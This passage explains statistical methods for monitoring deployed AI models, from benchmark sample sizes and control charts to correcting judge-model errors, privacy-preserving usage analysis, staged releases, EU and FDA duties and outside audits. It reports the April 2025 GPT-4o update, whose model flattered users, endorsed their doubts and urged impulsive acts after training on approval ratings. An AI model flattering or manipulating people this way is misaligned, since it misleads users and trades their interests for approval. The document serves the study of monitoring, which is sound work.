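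Since 2025, researchers have also tracked token probabilities, which some APIs return with each reply. Suppose a change lowers the probability of one token from 60% to 57%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need about 4,200 replies from before the change and 4,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A tester who sees the probabilities might need only a few. But as Yuan and colleagues' example showed, rounding alone can move a token's probability by 3 points, so the tester first has to measure how much the probability varies when nothing has changed.

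These tests can be too sensitive for some purposes. For example, a new type of GPU may change the probabilities without making the answers worse. The tests detect a change, but the tester still needs graded answers to find out whether users are worse off.

### How many items it takes

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. To compare an accuracy of $p_1$ in one period with $p_2$ in another, using different items each time, the number of items per period is approximately

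$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks per period. That is 28 times as many as GardenBench has, and running them would cost about $1,400 at the same price per task.

Testers need fewer items if they use the same ones in both periods. About 870 items are enough to detect a 3-point fall if 10% of them have a different result in the second period, and about 350 are enough if only 4% do. Reusing items therefore helps most when the model gives consistent answers.

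A fault that affects few requests is much harder to detect, because the unaffected requests dilute its effect on average accuracy. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of requests correctly, but only 60% of those sent to the wrong server. The table applies the formula for unpaired items to the shares of requests affected by Anthropic's routing fault. The 20-point loss is hypothetical, since Anthropic didn't publish a figure for it.

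| Share of requests misrouted | Fall in average accuracy | Items needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 79 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 3.2 points | 2,600 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, early August) | 0.16 points | 980,000 |
| 0.18% (Amazon's cloud, peak) | 0.036 points | 19 million |

In early August, then, even a very large daily benchmark would probably have missed a fault like this. Comparing distributions doesn't avoid the problem, because a fault in 0.8% of requests can change the total variation distance by at most 0.008. The provider, unlike an outsider, can test each group of servers separately because it knows which server handled each request. All the requests to the faulty group would then be affected, and 79 items per group would be enough to detect the fault in this example.

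It also helps to check replies for something that should almost never appear. If a fault puts Thai characters into one English reply in 1,000, a simple program that scans 3,000 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same fault might lower average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But someone has to know what to look for, and Anthropic added its check for unexpected characters only after such a fault had occurred.

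### Testing every day without constant false alarms

If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate runs every day, the chance of at least one false alarm over two weeks is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%. Over a year, each model would have about 18 false alarms. People would soon stop investigating alarms, and might then ignore a real fault.

Factories that measure their products every day have the same problem, and they use *control charts* to deal with it. The tester runs the test over a period when the service seems to be working normally and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the daily scores. After that, a score triggers an alarm only if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance about once in 370 days. A dashboard with 16 models would still have a false alarm about every 23 days.

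Suppose the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 2 points, roughly what we'd expect with 105 tasks if the results of ten change from one day to the next. The lower limit is then 74%. If the model's accuracy falls to 77% and stays there, each day's score has only a 6.7% chance of being below the limit, so the first alarm comes after 15 days on average.

A *cumulative sum* chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from several days:

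$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (80 - x_t) - 1.5\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the score on day $t$. The 1.5 is half the fall that the tester wants to detect, and it keeps ordinary variation from building up. If the score is 77% every day, the sum rises by 1.5 a day and reaches 7.5 on day five. With an alarm level of 6.7, this chart detects a 3-point fall in about five days on average. It gives a false alarm about once in two years, which is also the rate for the lower limit of the ordinary chart.

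These figures depend on a good baseline. A standard deviation calculated from 14 days can easily be wrong by 20%, and limits that are too narrow cause many more false alarms. If the baseline period already contains a fault, faulty service will count as normal. The sum can also miss a fault that lasts only a few hours, such as the worst of the misrouting on August 31.

After an alarm, the tester can start looking for the cause by running the test again, in case the fault was temporary, and by reading the replies that changed, since a new format may have caused scoring errors. It also helps to run the same test every day on an open model whose parameters and software stay fixed. If both models' scores fall on the same day, the fault is probably in the test. If only the commercial model's score falls, the tester can compare its API with the product that people use, because a change in the system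 prompt may affect only one of them.

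## Evaluating live use and acting on what is found

A daily benchmark repeats the same questions, so it can't reveal failures on other requests. The provider has to grade real conversations to find and count those failures. Software records conversations and passes a sample to a judge model. The provider then estimates the rate of each kind of failure, raises an alert if it is too high, fixes the fault, and adds the failure to the tests for the next release.

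### Recording and sampling conversations

A record of the user's message and the reply is rarely enough to trace a fault. To find a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests, an engineer also needs to know the model version, the system prompt, the settings, the tool results and which group of servers handled the request.

Complaints and low ratings are a good place to look for failures, but they give a misleading picture of how common failures are. Suppose users give a thumbs-down in 2% of conversations. Reviewers grade 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the rest, and find failures in 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. Pooling the two samples would give a failure rate of 5.25%. A correct estimate weights the rate $\hat{p}_h$ in each group by the group's share $W_h$ of all conversations:

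$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.005 = 0.0069,$$

or 0.69%. In this example, 71% of the failures occur in conversations that nobody rated badly.

Replies from one conversation also tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ replies per conversation and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For ten replies and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 10,000 replies from 1,000 conversations give an estimate about as precise as 3,600 replies from separate conversations would.

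### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the judge flags a share $q$ of the sampled replies. Its *sensitivity*, $Se$, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity*, $Sp$, is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, the flags consist of real failures and false alarms:

$$q = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

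$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

If a judge flags 0.2% of replies and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999, the true failure rate is 0.001/0.899, or about 0.11%. In 100,000 replies, the judge would catch 100 of 111 real failures and also flag 100 acceptable replies. Half of its flags are false, even though it correctly passes 99.9% of acceptable replies, because acceptable replies are so much more common than failures.

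The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. The table keeps the other two figures the same.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9985 | 0.06% | 25% |
| 0.999 | 0.11% | 50% |
| 0.9995 | 0.17% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.22% | 100% |

Reviewers would have to check about 100,000 acceptable replies to measure specificity with a standard error of 0.0001. Checking flagged replies takes much less work. If reviewers read 200 of them and half are real failures, that share has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The true failure rate is then the flagged rate times the share of flags that are real failures, divided by the sensitivity. This gives 0.2% × 0.5 / 0.9, which is again 0.11%.

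Sensitivity is still hard to measure because only about one in 9,000 unflagged replies is a missed failure. Reviewers can concentrate on replies the judge scored just below its threshold and weight the results as in the thumbs-down example.

False flags also make improvements look smaller. If a repair halved the true rate, the flagged rate would fall only from 0.20% to 0.15%. Judges are sensitive to wording, so a new model's style could change their error rates. The provider therefore needs to recheck a sample of flags after each release.

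### Analyzing conversations without exposing users

Grading live use means processing what people tell a chatbot about their health, work and relationships. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study such conversations in aggregate. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model gives each group a title, and the system drops groups that contain too few users. A later study of ChatGPT use by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues also published only aggregate results.

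The protection removes detail. A failure that affects five people may fall below the minimum group size and disappear. Summaries also remove the user's own wording, so an analyst who sees only summaries couldn't discover that a model gives worse advice when people type in lowercase. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes Clio's developers on this trade-off between protection and detail. It also cites their warning that patterns found in one company's conversations may not hold for another's.

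*Differential privacy* gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to the published counts, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's data was included. If each user can change a count by at most 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation is about 14, which hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 8 useless. Aggregate methods are therefore better for studying common uses than for finding rare failures.

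### Releasing a new version in stages

In *shadow running*, the provider sends a copy of each live request to the new version but shows users only the old version's reply. This reveals crashes, slow replies and differences between the two versions' answers. Like deployment simulation, it can't show how users react to the new version, since their next message responds to the old version's reply. With agents, the provider also has to block the new version's actions, or both versions might book the same flight.

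A *gradual release* gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a fault and shows how real users react. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, 1% of users would have about 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would then have a 63% chance of appearing on the first day, though someone would still have to notice it. If the early users are volunteers or all live in one country, differences between their results and everyone else's may come from the users rather than the model.

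A *randomized comparison*, or A/B test, avoids that problem by assigning users to the old or new version at random. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them is good evidence that the version caused it. Providers usually keep each user on one version, because otherwise a reply from one version would influence the other version's later replies in the same conversation.

When failures are rare, comparing their rates between two versions takes very large groups. Detecting a rise from 100 to 120 failures per 100,000 conversations takes about 430,000 conversations per version, by the same formula used to compare two periods of a benchmark. Providers often rely on users' ratings and activity because these are much easier to compare, but a version that people like isn't always better for them.

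### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results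 and released the update.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes may together have caused the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The A/B test also included thumbs ratings among its measures. This made it poorly suited to catching the fault, because training had rewarded the model for the same kind of approval that the test counted as success. The random assignment may have worked properly. Users probably did prefer the new replies, at least at first, and OpenAI took that preference as evidence of quality.

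By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the fault, since the ratings from a small group had already looked good.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its process:

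- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even when A/B results were good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- Even small updates would come with an announcement and a list of known limitations.

These were plans, and the post gives no evidence of how well they worked. A rule letting testers' doubts block a release would have addressed this case most directly, because those doubts were OpenAI's only warning.

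### From a live failure to the next release test

A provider that grades live use will find more failures than it can repair at once. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest ranking risks by expected loss:

$$L = \sum_i p_i\,C_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $C_i$ its cost. Suppose a needless request for confirmation costs a user 1 unit and occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies, while deleting a user's files costs 500 units and occurs once. The deletions contribute five times as much to the expected loss, although the requests are 100 times as common. The costs are a matter of judgment, so the provider should check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the ranking.

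After a repair, the release test should include the original request along with paraphrases, versions with typos and translations, because the model may have learned to handle only the original wording. The test should also include similar requests where the old behavior was right, since training a model to flatter people less, for example, could make it disagree with users who are correct. It helps to keep some of the rewordings from the people who make the repair, so that they can't tailor the repair to the test.

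A growing list of past failures helps catch those that return, but the pass rate on it doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, the provider needs a new sample of live conversations. If the failure rate was 0.11%, about 2,700 randomly chosen conversations without a failure would be good evidence that the rate has fallen. Showing a tenfold fall would take about 27,000 conversations without a failure.

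*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a small field example, a digital receptionist that answers in Mandarin, Cantonese and English in the lobby of an international financial institution. Meng's evaluation software saves each failure with the question, language, system version, score and reviewer's decision, then tests it again after a repair.

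In the pilot, Meng asked the system the same 27 questions in all three languages. The 81 replies scored an average of 23.15 out of 24, but scores for 14 of the questions differed between languages. The gap was at least 3 points for five of those questions, and the largest was 9. The automated judge also labeled some low-scoring replies "excellent" in its separate risk rating, so anyone who relied on that label would have missed them.

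The pilot used the same underlying model for all three languages, so differences between models can't explain the gaps. Run-to-run variation or inconsistent grading could explain some of them. The pilot shows that comparing equivalent questions can reveal problems that an average hides, but Meng doesn't present it as evidence that the full loop of repair and retesting reduces failures.

### How well monitoring works in practice

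For the NIST report, numbered AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently |
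| Human factors | Whether people get good, transparent answers |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects benefit people |

Human factors made up a larger share of comments at the workshops than in the papers, which suggests that researchers may be neglecting them.

The main problem with methods is a lack of trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and that measures designed for one use didn't transfer to another. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A model's developer often can't see how other companies use it, and those companies can't see much of how the model works. Competition encourages fast releases, and openness brings paperwork with little reward. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and examples,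 so their report doesn't show how common each problem is.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews the evidence for available monitoring tools, using 37 academic sources and 57 others, such as company documents. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine (12%) evaluated monitoring in live production.

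For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside academic journals and includes many vendors' claims. Naveed and colleagues also found that existing tools largely automate problem detection, while people still do much of the investigation and repair. A company could therefore buy a tool that produces alerts and still lack the staff to act on them.

Even in medicine, where devices are already regulated, AI tools may get little oversight after deployment. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after deployment. Yesil doesn't name the review, so the claim is hard to check, and the studies may have left out mechanisms that the hospitals had. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and reported everything, the result would be compatible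 with up to 22% of deployments having such oversight. *From Algorithm to Bedside* similarly claims that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that surveillance is rarely funded.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) covers the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. These counts show how little evidence there is that the devices help patients, but they don't measure whether manufacturers monitor accuracy after a sale.

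### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets duties partly according to what a system is for. Its high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 (reproduced on the website SpringLex, 2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident.

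In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed the main high-risk rules. They now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to regulated products from August 2, 2028. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

Sources disagree about when the monitoring and reporting duties begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives August 2, 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates for incident reporting.

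The later dates seem the better reading. The amendment postpones three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is unclear which systems the duties in Articles 72 and 73 would cover. Those articles are in another chapter, which may explain the earlier date. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* does not resolve the question, because it predates the amendment.

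Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. If a provider keeps updating a product's model and system prompt, the exemption will depend on which updates count as significant.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and their incident reporting falls under Article 55, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes. These duties have applied since August 2025, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the same timetable as the code: developers provide an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep records for at least five years.

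The US FDA increasingly emphasizes monitoring AI medical devices after deployment and controlling changes to them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. For example, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one. FDA guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers must by law report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that the shift toward oversight in use will help patients only if regulators enforce it and someone pays for it.

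Banks have less guidance on generative and agentic AI. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, excludes both.

### Outside access to usage data

A provider usually decides for itself which conversations to sample, which failures to count and which results to publish. Outsiders can test the model, but they can't see how often a failure occurs in use. Participants in the NIST workshops called this problem "information asymmetry in monitoring". Public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, are a partial substitute, though they work poorly for agents. With independent access, outsiders could check whether a published rate is accurate and find problems that the provider has a commercial reason to overlook.

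Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing activity logs. The logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them. Removing names doesn't always protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's actions could still identify a user. Logs may also contain trade secrets or attack methods that work. The cost of preparing the data and supervising access would be hardest on small companies.

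These objections apply more strongly to handing over raw logs than to an audit on the provider's own systems. An auditor could write the judge's instructions, have the provider run the judge on a random sample, and receive only the counts. To estimate how many flags are real, the auditor would need to read some flagged replies, with identifying details removed. Reading 200 replies at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a large provider, though measuring very rare failures would take far more.

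The EU's July amendment generally makes the European Commission's AI Office the supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and to preserve relevant data, and it can appoint independent experts to help. It can use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so researchers don't gain access to the data.

An auditor who never sees the full logs also has to trust that the provider's sample is random. The auditor can partly check this by holding 1,000 conversations with the product through ordinary accounts and then asking the provider which of them are in the sample. If the provider samples 1% of conversations at random, the sample should include about ten of them, and the chance that it includes none is less than 1 in 20,000.
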